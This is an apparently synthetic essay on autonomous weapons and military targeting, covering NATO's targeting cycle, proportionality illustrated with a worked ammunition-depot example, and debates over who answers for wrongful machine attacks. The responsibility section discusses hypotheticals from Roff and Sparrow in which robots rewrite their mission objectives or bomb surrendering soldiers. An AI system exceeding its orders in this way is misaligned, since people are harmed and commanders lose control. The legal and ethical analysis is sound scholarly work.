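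Suppose a drone watching the ruined bridge sees forty lorries gathering at a disused ferry landing. Someone has to answer the same questions as for the bridge, but within minutes: what the lorries are carrying, whether an attack would serve the commander's plan, who lives nearby and which weapon is free. Cherry and Johnson explain that US forces, which use almost the same six phases, fit the methods of phases 2, 3 and 4 into a single step of phase 5 and then put the options to a commander.

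A weapon that finds targets on the move also enters at phase 5. Someone launches it after the Council, the commander and the staffs have done their work. If its orders are as narrow as the radar munition's, it only has to determine where and when to strike. A weapon with orders as broad as the river system's has to do the work of phases 2 to 4 itself, deciding whether the lorries are a valid target and whether they matter more than the road bridge.

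NATO settles such questions beforehand for targets too important to wait. The task force commander approves a matrix with a row for each type of target. Each row gives the target's priority, the desired effect, who may approve the attack, the acceptable risk to NATO's own forces, the permitted level of collateral damage and how certain the identification must be. In NATO's sample matrix, a component commander may approve an attack on a dangerous anti-aircraft missile system. An attack on a loaded Scud launcher needs the task force commander's approval, and action against the enemy's political leaders needs SACEUR's.

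Much of a row like this could be written into a weapon's software. But the sample has only five rows, and commanders are supposed to keep the number of categories small, because priorities are useless if they cover everything. Any target outside the approved sets has to go to the Council. The matrix works because it covers only a few foreseeable emergencies and people decide the other cases.

Much fighting never goes through the targeting cycle. NATO's procedures don't apply to close combat or limit self-defence, and a separate category, "combat engagement", covers attacks too urgent for either kind of targeting. A private who shoots at a man carrying a rifle doesn't consult a target list, so a machine doing the private's job would not be taking over the work of a targeting staff. Roff's premise about the targeting process is therefore too broad, though it holds much better for attacks on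 bridges, depots and headquarters.

### What practitioners told Ekelhof

Doctrine describes how staffs should decide. To find out how staffs think they decide in practice, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof took part in targeting courses and wargames, watched simulations and exercises, and talked to more than fifty practitioners from several countries, including commanders, planners, intelligence officers, weapons specialists and legal advisers. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) reports that selection is "controlled top down" and spread over several phases, and that much of it has no direct connection with firing a weapon.

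The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned her research, and the defence ministry cleared the article for release, but her account is not especially flattering to the militaries that gave her access. Her sources were insiders describing their own work, and she drew on exercises, which are more orderly than wars. She concentrates on deliberate targeting and leaves aside the particular problems of using autonomous technology in dynamic targeting, where an autonomous weapon would have the most freedom.

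Staffs can need many months to understand a system such as a railway or an oil industry well enough to choose targets in it, so they ought to start in peacetime. But it is politically awkward for NATO to study how to attack a country it is at peace with. Ekelhof writes that members learned in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State that they could easily run out of prepared targets within days or at most weeks. After that, she warns, targeting can turn into a game of Whac-A-Mole, in which forces hit whatever pops up. US Air Force doctrine describes a similar danger, that people absorbed in daily details may slip into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

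An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that 85 to 90 per cent of targeting is intelligence work. Ekelhof doesn't vouch for the figure, but she agrees that intelligence is often decisive, so her main recommendation is to study autonomous targeting instead of autonomous weapons. Software that decides which drone footage an analyst sees, or labels a person in it as a combatant, can affect the target list at least as much as a weapon that fires by itself. Yet debates about autonomous weapons usually ignore such software because it carries no explosives. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) similarly argues that data fusion and intelligence analysis often determine which target an attacker hits.

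In Ekelhof's account, each step in the targeting process limits what later steps can control. If software never shows the analysts a ferry landing, the board can't consider it and the commander can't rank it, even though all of them exercise proper judgement on the remaining targets.

She expected armed forces to want software for the months-long study of enemy systems. No military had such software in 2018, and she noted that it would have to recommend targeting strategies suited to the commander's aims, or help a person do so. Such software would be closer to Roff's machine strategist than any weapon in service at the time, and it would probably run on a server at headquarters.

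### How much of Roff's argument survives

The field research and the doctrine both support Roff's view that choosing targets involves more than recognizing them. Staffs are supposed to be able to trace every target back to the commander's objectives, and then to the Council's aims for the war. A machine that carried out phases 1 to 4 would need to understand how the old border, the ground assault and the railway bridge are connected.

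The cycle also supports the objection that "inherently strategic" is too strong. The Council had made the strategic decisions about the bridge before anyone drew up a target list. It had decided whether to fight, for what purpose, and against which categories of target. A machine could take over the work of the analysts and the board and still be bound by those decisions, as they were.

Roff's fear that machines would make humans redundant also assumes that there is a single job to take over. The targeting cycle has dozens of small ones, and an army could automate them one at a time, perhaps starting with sorting footage, then ranking possible targets, then estimating harm. No government would ever have to decide that a machine should select targets. Gradual automation seems a likelier route to the outcome Roff feared than the one she described, and a ban on weapons that choose their own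 targets wouldn't prevent it.

### Hundreds of targets a day

A careful targeting cycle takes time and people, and European armed forces expect to be short of both. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-affiliated institute in Germany, argues in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* that the alliance can't handle hundreds of targets a day. It proposes digitizing the whole process, which it thinks could raise capacity more than tenfold without adding human targeteers. The proposal applies the force-multiplier view to targeting staff rather than soldiers.

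*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, is more cautious. It mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, whereas counter-terrorism campaigns might involve one planned operation every few weeks. Ministers and senior officers became used to following sensitive strikes closely, but Tollast, Sylvia and Savill don't think they could do so in a large war. Middle-ranking and even junior commanders would have to approve most strikes. Some of their decisions would inevitably cause serious civilian harm or provoke the enemy to escalate, and ministers would be blamed for decisions they hadn't seen.

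These predictions rest partly on interviews with officials, service members and people in industry. Four technology and defence companies, Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, supported the project, but Tollast and colleagues still warn that quick, decentralized strikes may wear an enemy down without defeating it. In Ukraine, they see some evidence that hunting drone crews can draw surveillance away from more valuable targets such as supply centres. Under NATO's doctrine, higher headquarters would strike further back, for instance by bombing rail yards and bridges to keep drone crews from getting within range. A brigade with excellent sensors might keep destroying drone crews without considering those other targets.

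Tollast and colleagues expect tactical decisions to have strategic effects more often as junior units gain weapons that reach enemy headquarters and supply lines. This makes the levels of war somewhat harder to separate, so the people who write those units' orders need to anticipate more consequences.

The same pressure affects the human role in British plans. Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across its forces. Slides from an industry day in March 2026 listed "automation by default, human by exception" among the guiding principles for targeting. Tollast and colleagues found that practitioners often had no shared understanding of how their jobs would change. The researchers advise senior officials and ministers to get used to delegating, "or at least be more precise in the parameters they set out".

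### Keeping command

Cherry and Johnson, two military lawyers who were teaching at the US Naval War College, argue that the existing targeting cycle already gives commanders enough control over autonomous weapons. In phase 1, they write, rules of engagement can limit such a weapon's targets, range, munitions and time in the air. In phase 2, the weapon might help develop targets, though Cherry and Johnson are wary of letting it validate them without a person. In phase 3, planners compare it with every other available weapon and may well prefer an ordinary missile. In phase 4, the commander may approve it only if convinced, in good faith, that the civilian harm won't be excessive, and must keep reviewing that judgement until the attack.

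Cherry and Johnson compare the weapon to a platoon of Marines, who get a mission and a purpose from their commander and choose how to carry it out within the law and their orders. The comparison works well for the railway bridge, where people have made nearly all the choices before launch. It is less reassuring when the weapon searches for its own targets, because a platoon leader can tell when to stop and ask, and a machine may not. Rules of engagement can't solve this problem, since they cover only situations that someone foresaw. Cherry and Johnson accept that a weapon could assess which precautions are feasible, provided the commander is reasonably certain that it can. That certainty would depend on testing, which can only include situations the testers thought of.

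Deveraux, writing for the US Army War College in January 2026, finds that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers at length how to get approval to develop one but has little on when a commander may use it. Deveraux proposes four requirements. The people who plan for and use the weapons would need special training and certification. A trained staff would have to complete the legal planning for each engagement, as it does for other destructive munitions. Commanders would have to work through a checklist of restrictions for each mission. An unintended attack would require an investigation and a report, perhaps to a database like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation accidents.

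Deveraux applies these requirements to three kinds of mission in which machines have historically done part of the killing unsupervised: hunting critical targets, protecting forces against incoming missiles, and denying ground to the enemy, which armies have long done with mines. In all three, a staff can make the main decision beforehand, such as what to hunt, what to defend or which valley to close. Because of this, the missions are sensible places to start but don't test the requirements very hard.

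Deveraux also argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them their missions and decide when and where to use them. If so, the commander controls a mine and the river system equally, although one explodes when someone steps on it and the other may decide which of two towns loses its bridge. Control in this sense is a basis for deciding who should answer for the weapon, but not for judging how much the commander knew about what it would attack. Deveraux warns against keeping the authority to use the weapons at unnecessarily high levels. That is probably right for a minefield or a missile defence. But a junior commander who orders a machine to cut an army's supplies could meet all four requirements and still have no idea whether it would choose the railway bridge, the lorries at the ferry or something across the border.

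## What distinction and proportionality require someone to judge

NATO ties every target to the commander's plan because armies fight better that way. Its governments could rewrite that doctrine, but they have much less freedom to change the law. If applying the rules on attack requires knowing what a campaign is for, then a machine that applies them needs that information too, however its owners organize their headquarters.

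### Two halves of a military objective

To count as a military objective under Article 52, an object must contribute effectively to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage at the time.

The first half concerns the enemy. An attacker can sometimes see how the enemy is using an object, as when there are mortars in a school playground. But an object can also qualify through its "purpose", which means its intended future use. A ferry that has only carried tourists may qualify if the enemy plans to move a battalion on it, and an attacker can know of that plan only from intelligence.

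The second half of the test, whether destroying the object offers a definite advantage, depends on the attacker's own plans. Sinking the ferry offers none if the attacker's troops will hold both banks by Wednesday. The two halves usually give the same answer, because whatever helps the enemy is usually worth taking away. They give different answers when the attacker's plans have made an object irrelevant, and a sensor pointed at the ferry can't detect those plans.

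Soldiers are simpler to judge as targets. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that the law allows attacks on uniformed enemy soldiers at any time and place, even while they sleep. The attacker doesn't have to judge what killing one of them adds to the campaign. A machine that fought only uniformed soldiers, far from any civilians, could follow the rule of distinction with no more understanding of strategy than a private has.

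A campaign's needs can still affect distinction, because they can affect how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares national positions on this. Britain presumes that someone is a civilian only when there is substantial doubt about their status, while Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a single threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger of misidentification. On that view, whoever sets the threshold has to know roughly how much military value the target has. Being 80 per cent sure, for example, might justify firing on a lorry that seems to carry a missile aimed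 at a city, but not on one that seems to carry army blankets.

### Advantage from the attack as a whole

Proportionality requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In its 1987 commentary on the treaty, the ICRC took "concrete and direct" to mean substantial and relatively close, and excluded gains that are barely perceptible or would appear only in the long term. On this reading, a commander has to focus on the engagement at hand and can't justify killing civilians in a raid by hoping that it will eventually help to win the war.

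Britain, Germany, Italy, Canada and others have read it more broadly. When they joined the treaty, they declared that they would judge advantage from the attack as a whole, and not only from isolated or particular parts of it. They had good reason, because an advantage can depend on several strikes together. If an army could trap an enemy force by destroying six bridges in one night, a lawyer who judged each strike alone would find that the first five gained almost nothing, because the enemy could still leave by the sixth bridge.

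The declarations don't settle where an attack ends. Bombing six bridges in one night is plainly a single attack, but six weeks of raids on a railway might count as one attack or many. In the spring of 1944, Allied aircraft bombed the Pas-de-Calais heavily, partly to persuade Germany that the invasion would come there rather than in Normandy. Destroying a bridge near Calais did little to help troops landing 200 kilometres away, except as part of that deception. The US Defense Department's law of war manual goes further than the declarations and allows commanders to assess advantage in the full context of the war strategy.

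On the more sensible reading of proportionality, a staff may count what a group of strikes does for the campaign, but not everything the war might achieve. If a commander could count final victory as the advantage of every strike, a government that wanted victory badly enough could justify almost any number of civilian deaths. Even the narrower reading makes the lawfulness of a strike depend on the campaign's aims.

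### One depot, four plans

Suppose an enemy army keeps 6,000 artillery shells in a depot on the edge of a town. Its guns in the sector fire 600 shells a day and have one day's supply beside them. If the attacker destroys the depot tonight, the guns will run out tomorrow night, and lorries won't restore the supply until five days after the strike. The enemy will fire almost nothing for four days, or about 2,400 fewer shells than it otherwise would. The explosion would probably kill fifteen people in the flats next door.

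Suppose also that it takes ten shells, on average, to kill or wound one soldier advancing in the open, and 200 to kill or wound one in a trench. The value of four quiet days then depends on what the attacker plans to do with them.

| Attacker's plan | Own casualties avoided | Other gains | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault in this sector from tomorrow night | 2,400 ÷ 10 = 240 | A better chance of taking the ground | 15 |
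| Assault in this sector in ten days | 2,400 ÷ 200 = 12 | Few, because supplies recover before the assault | 15 |
| Assault 80 kilometres to the south from tomorrow night | 2,400 ÷ 200 = 12 | Few, because these shells couldn't reach the south in time | 15 |
| Assault to the south, with a feint in this sector | 2,400 ÷ 200 = 12 | Two enemy brigades may stay here to meet an attack that isn't coming | 15 |

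The depot and the estimate of civilian deaths are the same in every row. The depot easily passes the first half of the military-objective test because ammunition depots are military by nature. A commander who orders the strike accepts one civilian death for every sixteen casualties avoided under the first plan, and five for every four under the second. Many officers would probably order the strike under the first plan, but they would have great trouble defending it under the second.

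If the general postpones the assault at midnight, when a weapon is already on its way, a strike that was probably lawful at eleven o'clock becomes hard to justify, even though the weapon's cameras still show the same depot and flats.

If the strike is a feint, its value to the whole operation may far outweigh twelve casualties, but the deception works only if very few people know about it. A general would not want to load that plan into a weapon that might land intact on the enemy's side. The officers who calculate civilian harm may not know about the plan either, which is one reason someone with a view of the whole campaign has to approve the attack.

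### What software could estimate

Software could supply many of these numbers, perhaps more accurately than staff officers could. It could recognize the depot, estimate the stock from the lorries going in and out, predict how long resupply would take, model the explosion, and work out how many people are usually at home at two in the morning. Heller notes that armies already have methods for estimating civilian harm, and the legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that programmers could build these methods into a weapon. If it were given the attacker's plan, software could also do the sums in the table.

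The commander has to supply the plan, because nobody can detect whether the assault will begin tomorrow or in ten days until someone has decided it. A capable program might predict the order, as a good staff officer might, but the commander could still give a different one.

The commander also has to say how much harm is too much. Write C for the expected civilian deaths and A for the casualties avoided. In its simplest form, the commander's standard is:

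C ≤ k × A

The number k is the most civilian deaths the commander will accept for each casualty avoided. The depot strike passes under the first plan if k is at least 1/16. If avoiding casualties is the only advantage that counts, the strike passes under the other three plans only if k is at least 5/4. Software can estimate C and, once it has the plan, A, but it can't work out from pictures of the depot what k should be.

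Even this formula leaves out a lot. For example, it can't count the two brigades held in the wrong sector unless someone converts them into casualties avoided. The legal scholar Elliot Winter has proposed doing this by weighing the lives lost and injuries caused against the lives saved and injuries prevented. Heller thinks this won't always work, because the things being weighed are often too different. An officer may have to compare the loss of a town's vital infrastructure with the destruction of one tank and the four soldiers in it.

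Many experts doubt that anyone should write such numbers down. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports on a workshop that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held in November 2022 for 27 legal experts from governments, international organizations and universities. Several of them warned that encoding proportionality would require users to quantify how much they value different things. A machine-learning system's recommendations would imply a value of k even if the system learned from past strikes and nobody chose one, and the commander might never find out what that value was.

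If an army writes such numbers into its software, they could also change how officers understand the law. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that military use of AI makes targeting law more mechanical and objective. That might bring some consistency, since two officers can now call a strike "excessive" and mean very different things. It might also lead officers to treat a programmer's default as the legal limit.

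In 2013, Schmitt thought machines were unlikely to be able to assess military advantage robustly in the near future, because the modern battlefield is too complex and changes too quickly. AI has improved so much since then that this is now a weak reason for doubt. But better AI wouldn't solve the problem in the depot example, because two of the missing inputs are decisions that someone still has to make.

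### Duties on people, not weapons

A machine needs these inputs only if it has to do the legal weighing, and the military ethicist Nathan Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that it doesn't. Rifles and grenades can't tell a soldier from a civilian, and nobody expects them to, because the law binds the people who use them. A weapon that sometimes mistakes a bulldozer for a tank is unsuitable for a building site but may be lawful in an empty desert.

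Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work there, mostly cleaners and secretaries, and a few dozen more people work in the office building next door. Wood stipulates that the centre is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognizes uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful and that choosing the bomb would be illegal, since the drone would do the same job with fewer civilian deaths.

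A natural objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner as a bystander, whereas the drone picks the cleaner out and shoots. Wood replies that the commander directs both weapons at the same building with the same intention, knowing that civilians will probably die. The drone isn't an agent that could break the law itself, so any breach would have to lie in the commander's choice, and the commander chose the less harmful weapon.

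This is a good answer for one building but less convincing for a drone that searches a whole district for command centres, because the commander hasn't directed it at any particular building. The treaty prohibits attacks that aren't directed at a "specific military objective", and experts at the SIPRI workshop disagreed about whether a class of targets can be specific enough.

The argument also relies heavily on the figure of twenty deaths, which Wood reasonably assumes because the article is about distinction. But someone had to decide what destroying the centre was worth, and the depot example suggests that this would depend on the campaign. The drone doesn't need to judge military advantage because its commander has already judged it for that one building on that day.

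Wood also describes a rule, dating from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, that courts should judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. This rule keeps people responsible in the depot example. A general who had postponed the assault and could still recall the weapon would struggle to defend the attack by saying that the weapon's sensors had found nothing new.

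### How far people can rely on a machine

Bruun and colleagues found broad agreement among workshop participants that the law lets people use autonomous functions to inform, support and carry out parts of these judgements. Participants also agreed that there were limits, but not on where they lie. They spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them, so readers can't tell which governments held which views.

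Participants gave four reasons for limiting reliance on machines. Some duties are addressed to people, such as the precautions required of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Machines can't be held accountable. Some judgements depend on values and context that technical indicators can't express. And some governments believe that unlimited reliance on machines would violate the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, which apply under the treaty in cases its rules don't cover.

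The reasons about duties and accountability establish who must make sure that an attack is lawful, but a commander can accept that duty and still rely on software, just as commanders rely on estimates from staff officers they have never met. The appeal to humanity is a moral argument, and governments disagree about its legal force. Only the reason about values and context concerns what a machine would have to understand. The depot example supports that reason, although the difficulty there comes more from people choosing part of the context than from turning the context into data.

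The United States and Britain accept fewer limits. They hold that the rules do not prohibit heavy reliance on machines if the decisions still reflect human agency and people remain accountable, and that people may exercise their judgement well before the weapon strikes. In the depot example, a judgement made on Monday is still good on Thursday as long as nobody has changed the plan in between.

Workshop participants also listed what the user of an autonomous weapon should know, including the kinds of target it may strike, what will make it fire, how the surroundings may affect it, when the user can step in, and how likely it is to make mistakes. These items all concern the weapon and the place where it will operate. The army's own plans are covered only by a general last item, factors relevant to whether the attack is lawful, although those plans may affect the attack's lawfulness more than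 any technical fault.

### Judging a target before anyone has found it

Sari argues that nobody can meet the ICRC's demand that people finish every legal assessment when they activate a weapon. The duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object that the weapon will hit, and at that point nobody knows which one it will be. Proportionality raises the same problem, because nobody can estimate the harm to flats beside a depot that no one has found yet.

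Sari divides verification into four tasks: collecting information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether a kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object in view is of that kind. With the Harpy, people decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and how close a match must be. The munition does the rest, which takes little judgment because it identifies a radar by the signal that makes it a target.

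Sari's other example starts from the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognizes targets from camera images. An operator ordinarily assigns it a target. Sari imagines a similar system that searches an area for both air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and divides its attacks among them. It would rely on learned visual features instead of a distinctive signal, so it could more easily misidentify targets. It would also have to choose between targets, and commanders' priorities differ. A commander who needs aircraft overhead will want the air-defence vehicles hit, while one with infantry under fire will want the guns hit. In Sari's example, people set the priorities beforehand, so the system applies the commander's preferences and doesn't form its own.

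If some legal duties can only be completed after launch, Sari sees three ways to meet them. The weapon can report its findings and let a person decide, which is slow. It can weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage itself. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians or their property might be harmed, which makes it much less useful, since few places contain no civilian property. Sari reports near-universal agreement that present AI can't do the weighing. The works cited for this agreement were published between 2016 and 2024, so they are better evidence of what lawyers thought then than of what the newest systems can do.

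A commander could set a ceiling on expected civilian deaths, as a middle option between weighing each case and always breaking off. Suppose the commander accepts one civilian death for every four casualties avoided, so k is 1/4, and destroying even the least useful depot in the district would avoid twelve casualties. Three civilian deaths are then acceptable at any depot there. A weapon programmed to break off any strike with more than three expected civilian deaths will stay within the commander's standard whichever depot it finds, even though the commander hasn't seen the depot and the weapon has no information about the campaign.

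The ceiling makes the dispute about timing less important than it looks. The commander makes the value judgement before launch, as the ICRC wants, and the weapon applies it to a particular object afterwards, as Sari says somebody must. But the ceiling does not rise when a depot is worth more. On the eve of the assault, the same k would allow sixty deaths at the depot by the town, yet the weapon would still not carry out a strike expected to kill fifteen. The ceiling is also safe only while the least useful depot is still worth twelve casualties. If the army pulls out of the sector, destroying a depot may no longer justify even three deaths. Limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search, which the ICRC also recommends, make it less likely that the plan will change while the weapon is still flying.

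The ICRC also wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. Most participants in the SIPRI workshop agreed that such objects cause fewer problems, because their status doesn't change from hour to hour. The restriction would remove most of the difficulty in distinction, but less of the difficulty in proportionality. An ammunition depot is military by nature, and the casualties avoided by destroying one still ranged from 12 to 240, so when civilians are nearby, somebody has to know what the strike is for to judge whether it is proportionate.

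Sari concludes that nothing in Article 57 reserves any of the four verification tasks to people. A machine could do them all if it met the standard that the law sets for humans and the benefit of relying on it outweighed the likely harm to civilians. But attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, so people must do the checking if they could do it more reliably without defeating the attack's purpose.

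### The soldier in the comparison

Heller disputes the common claim that only humans can make these judgements, arguing that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on the conclusion. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. Much of distinction also doesn't require knowing what anyone is thinking. Soldiers surrender through actions such as laying down their weapons and raising their hands, which a machine can learn to recognize.

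Heller discusses a Human Rights Watch scenario in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller accepts that if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing helpful, a person is more likely than a machine to understand the scene. But Heller adds that the soldier may well shoot if the children are fifteen and the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die.

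Heller makes the same argument about proportionality. Weighing military advantage against civilian harm will be hard for machines, but it is hard for people too, and they often work with old information. Civilians may walk into the target area during the fifteen minutes a cruise missile can spend in the air. More accurate weapons would at least make many of these comparisons easier by reducing the harm to civilians.

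This argument is persuasive about perception and self-control, and AI's progress since 2023 has strengthened it. It is less persuasive about the depot, because the person who decides on that strike is usually a commander with a staff and several hours to think, rather than an exhausted recruit. The decision also depends on more than accuracy. The general's order to assault tomorrow night makes the strike worth 240 casualties instead of twelve, and even a machine with perfect perception would have had to wait for that order.

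Heller argues that a machine sent to kill someone like Osama bin Laden would have little trouble with proportionality, because the military advantage would be so great that only massive civilian harm could be excessive. This case is easy because a government has already decided how much the man's death is worth, which it hasn't done for most bridges and depots.

### When the machine would have to comply by itself

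The law allows people and machines to divide the work of applying distinction and proportionality, provided that the attack as a whole meets the rules and that people have good reason to expect it will. A commander can point a weapon at one building, send it where there are no civilians, or set a low limit on the civilian harm it may cause. In each case the weapon can be lawful even if it has no information about the war. This is a serious problem for Roff's argument, because an army can get a great deal of use out of autonomous weapons without building the kind she had in mind.

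A weapon must itself be able to comply fully with targeting law when an army wants it to hunt for targets among civilians, out of contact, for longer than the plan is likely to last, and without passing up valuable targets. Such a weapon would need up-to-date information about its own side's campaign as well as the enemy's. It would have to work out what each strike would add to its side's campaign and recognize when a strike would no longer add anything. Planning staffs do this kind of work, so it is mostly operational.

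Targeting judgments become strategic when the plan no longer covers the situation. How many foreign civilians a state will kill to spare its own soldiers is a political question, and so is whether to keep fighting for a province after the enemy has offered to talk. A weapon that receives no updates will still have to act on some answer to these questions. Suppose one leaves on Monday to destroy depots before Friday's assault. If the general calls off the assault by Wednesday and nobody can tell the weapon, it could still kill people in the flats next to the depots on Thursday.

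## Who answers for a wrongful attack: the moral and legal arguments

If that strike on Thursday kills a family, it is hard to say who should answer for it. The general couldn't stop the weapon, and the programmers had never heard of the town. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when no person can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful harm. They have debated whether autonomous weapons create such gaps, but they have mostly considered machines that do a soldier's job, and the problem changes when a machine does part of a general's job.

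### Programmer, commander, machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft hasn't mistaken them for fighters, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft makes the decision.

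Sparrow thinks nobody can fight a war justly unless someone is answerable for the people it kills. He argues that an army without this accountability treats its enemies like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Accidents that are nobody's fault happen in every war, but Sparrow objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths, and he counts anti-personnel mines among them.

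The programmers are the first people who might be held responsible for a wrongful attack. But if they warned the buyers that the machine might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever used it anyway. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

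Holding the commander responsible seems more promising, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, including those in service in 2007. But if a machine really chooses its targets, the commander's orders influence but do not determine what it does, and Sparrow thinks it eventually becomes unfair to punish the commander for the machine's choices.

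The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that people would regret if the offender turned out to be innocent. No machine in 2007 came close to being able to suffer in this way. A machine that could would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put a person at risk.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them but understand too little to take the blame. An army could declare the commander responsible for whatever the machine does, but that would be unfair to the commander, while holding nobody responsible would wrong the people killed.

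The step about the commander is the weakest. Orders don't fully determine what soldiers do either, and armies still hold officers responsible for how their troops behave. But unlike a weapon, a soldier who shoots a prisoner can also stand trial, so the officer doesn't have to take all the blame. The law of command responsibility assumes this division of blame.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

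Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under effective control. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires a prosecutor to prove six things about a military commander:

1. The accused was a military commander or effectively acted as one.
2. The accused had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces.
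3. Those forces committed crimes within the Court's jurisdiction.
4. The accused knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crimes or were about to.
5. The accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for investigation and prosecution.
6. The crimes resulted from the accused's failure to control the forces properly.

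The Statute's wording includes the causal link in the last item, but lawyers have disagreed about whether command responsibility in general requires one, as the Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* explains. The fourth item is more lenient for civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

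A commander can't be guilty of failing to prevent a crime unless a subordinate commits one. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a crime normally requires intent and knowledge, and the International Criminal Court can try only human beings. An autonomous weapon's attack, however terrible, is therefore not a crime by a subordinate, and this problem arises before any question about the commander's knowledge or control.

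A prosecutor could treat the machine as the commander's weapon and charge the commander directly. But Article 30 would then require that the commander meant to cause the harm or was aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". A genuine mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked this intent or knowledge. Oddly, an officer can therefore be guilty of a war crime if they should have known that a platoon was about to shoot prisoners, but probably not if they should have known the same about a machine. National military law may still punish negligence in the second case, but usually as a lesser offence.

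In an early paper, *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots*, Roff imagined an American assault in 2034 in which several robots rewrite their mission objectives and fire on civilians and friendly troops. She wrote that roboticists would blame the commanding officer, because someone gave the robots permission to act. She disagreed, arguing that officers can't control machines that learn in this way, so they lack both the knowledge and the control that the doctrine of command responsibility requires.

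She also rejected strict liability, which would make the commander guilty without proof of fault, because it would "vitiate the entire doctrine". Command responsibility punishes officers for their own failure to supervise. If they are guilty however well they supervise, the doctrine no longer separates careful officers from careless ones, and it gives them less reason to be careful.

Roff's argument works better for the first such attack than for the second. Once officers have heard about robots that rewrote their objectives, they know that the same model may do it again. An officer who still deploys it may be morally to blame, even without knowing that a particular crime would follow.

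### Control over a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich denies that commanders lack control. He changes Sparrow's case so that a commander tells the drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone then bombs the surrendering soldiers by mistake.

On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. By this test, the commander doesn't control whether these particular soldiers die, because the same order might easily have led the drone to bomb someone else or nobody. The commander does control the broader outcome in which the drone flies and may bomb some target or none, and so controls whether to take that risk.

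Himmelreich describes a killer who switches on a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Because the killer has evil intentions, Himmelreich adds a case without them, in which a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander wanted everyone to survive and may have done nothing wrong, but still has to explain the decision. Himmelreich calls this being answerable, which doesn't always mean being to blame.

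Commanders can also foresee this kind of risk. If tests show that a weapon misidentifies one target in fifty, an officer who orders two hundred strikes should expect about four to be wrong, without knowing which. Himmelreich thinks the same reasoning covers a machine that sets out to attack the wrong people, since the commander takes that risk too by launching it.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody is responsible at all. But the broader outcome, in which the drone bombs some target or none, includes almost anything that could happen after launch, so a commander controls it by doing little more than deciding whether to launch. Himmelreich leaves open when an answerable commander is also blameworthy, and how unlikely a result can be and still count as part of the risk. These questions matter more as the weapon's orders get broader.

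Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating the weapon as a tool whose users share responsibility for it. His main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who told an army psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. The army left him on duty, and he and other soldiers raped a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. Green is clearly guilty, but Schieman also blames the leaders who kept arming a man they should have known was unfit to carry a weapon. A commander who uses a capable machine with no moral understanding is in a similar position.

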